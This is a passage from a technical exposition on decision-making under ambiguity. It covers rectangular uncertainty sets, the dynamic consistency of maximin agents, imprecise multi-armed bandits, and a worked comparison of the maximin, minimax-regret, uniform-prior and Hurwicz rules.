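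Rectangular sets are popular because they let the planner find the worst case separately at each state, without tracking how an adversary's choice at one state limits its choices at others. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how adapted versions of the classical algorithms can compute optimal policies efficiently when the sets are rectangular.

Rectangular sets also prevent an agent from abandoning its own plans. As *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maximin agent can condition each measure separately and remain consistent if its set of measures is rectangular. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) states that a two-stage set is rectangular when any allowed distribution of the data can be combined with any selection of allowed beliefs after seeing the data.

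This consistency can reduce the agent's guaranteed expected profit. In the earlier example of a ticket on the second of two bits, the plan to buy had a guaranteed expected profit of 0.1 before the agent saw the first bit. Making the set rectangular would allow the second bit to be 0 whatever the first bit was. The agent would then refuse the ticket from the start, so it would never change its mind, but it would also give up the expected profit.

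In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the adversary makes a new choice every round, so the hypotheses are rectangular across rounds. A learner can recover most of the lost reward in the coin example if its class contains narrower hypotheses. If the true bias is 0.5, the hypothesis that every toss has a bias between 0.49 and 0.51 guarantees 0.98 per pair, even if the bias changes from toss to toss. One could also treat each pair of tosses as a single round, because the set for one round can link the two biases.

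### Other decision rules

An agent can also keep its incomplete model and replace the maximin rule. Three alternatives are minimax regret, a prior over the unmodelled part, and Hurwicz's rule, which averages the best and worst cases. The interval bandit doesn't distinguish them from maximin if the agent must pick one arm, because both ends of arm 2's range are 0.1 higher than arm 1's. If the top of arm 1's range is raised to 1, the alternatives can choose a different arm from maximin.

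| Rule | Arm 1 in [0.3, 0.7], arm 2 in [0.4, 0.8] | Arm 1 in [0.3, 1], arm 2 in [0.4, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Arm 2 | Arm 2 |
| Minimax regret | Arm 2 | Arm 1 |
| Uniform prior | Arm 2 | Arm 1 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Arm 2 | Arm 1 |

Minimax regret selects the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. In the original bandit, arm 1 can fall short by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and arm 2 by only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it selects arm 2. An agent that can randomize can limit its expected shortfall to about 0.19 by pulling arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise, but this lowers its guaranteed expected reward from 0.4 to about 0.36.

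The rule's choice can also depend on options that the agent never takes. In the modified bandit, the largest shortfalls are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so an agent that can't randomize picks arm 1. Adding a third arm whose reward probability can be anything from 0 to 1 raises arm 1's largest shortfall to 0.7 and leaves arm 2's at 0.6, while the new arm's is 1. The agent therefore switches to arm 2, although the new arm provides no information about the other two.

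With a uniform prior, the arms' average rewards are 0.5 and 0.6 in the original bandit, and 0.65 and 0.6 in the modified one. Choosing by these averages is sensible if the unmodelled part is not adversarial and the prior is roughly right. But the prior turns the incomplete model into a complete one, so a learner may again fail to learn a true rule, as the Bayesian mixture did with the copying rule.

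The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for situations that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes as having very sparse evidence. The agent gives weight $\alpha$ to an action's worst case and $1-\alpha$ to its best case. In the original bandit, arm 1 scores $0.7 - 0.4\alpha$ and arm 2 scores $0.8 - 0.4\alpha$, so arm 2 scores higher for every $\alpha$. In the modified bandit, arm 1 scores $1 - 0.7\alpha$, which is higher than arm 2's score when $\alpha$ is below 2/3.

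Kosoy has shown that a maximin agent with a smaller set can reproduce a Hurwicz agent's choice. The construction gives each measure in the original set weight $\alpha$ and mixes it with the measure that is best for the action the Hurwicz agent chose. In the modified bandit with $\alpha = 1/2$, one such best measure gives the arms probabilities of 1 and 0.8. Mixing it in shrinks the arms' ranges to [0.65, 1] and [0.6, 0.8], so maximin picks arm 1. But the smaller set leaves out some of the possibilities the agent started with. If arm 1's true probability is 0.3, the agent gets 0.3 per round on average, less than half of the 0.65 its new hypothesis appears to guarantee.
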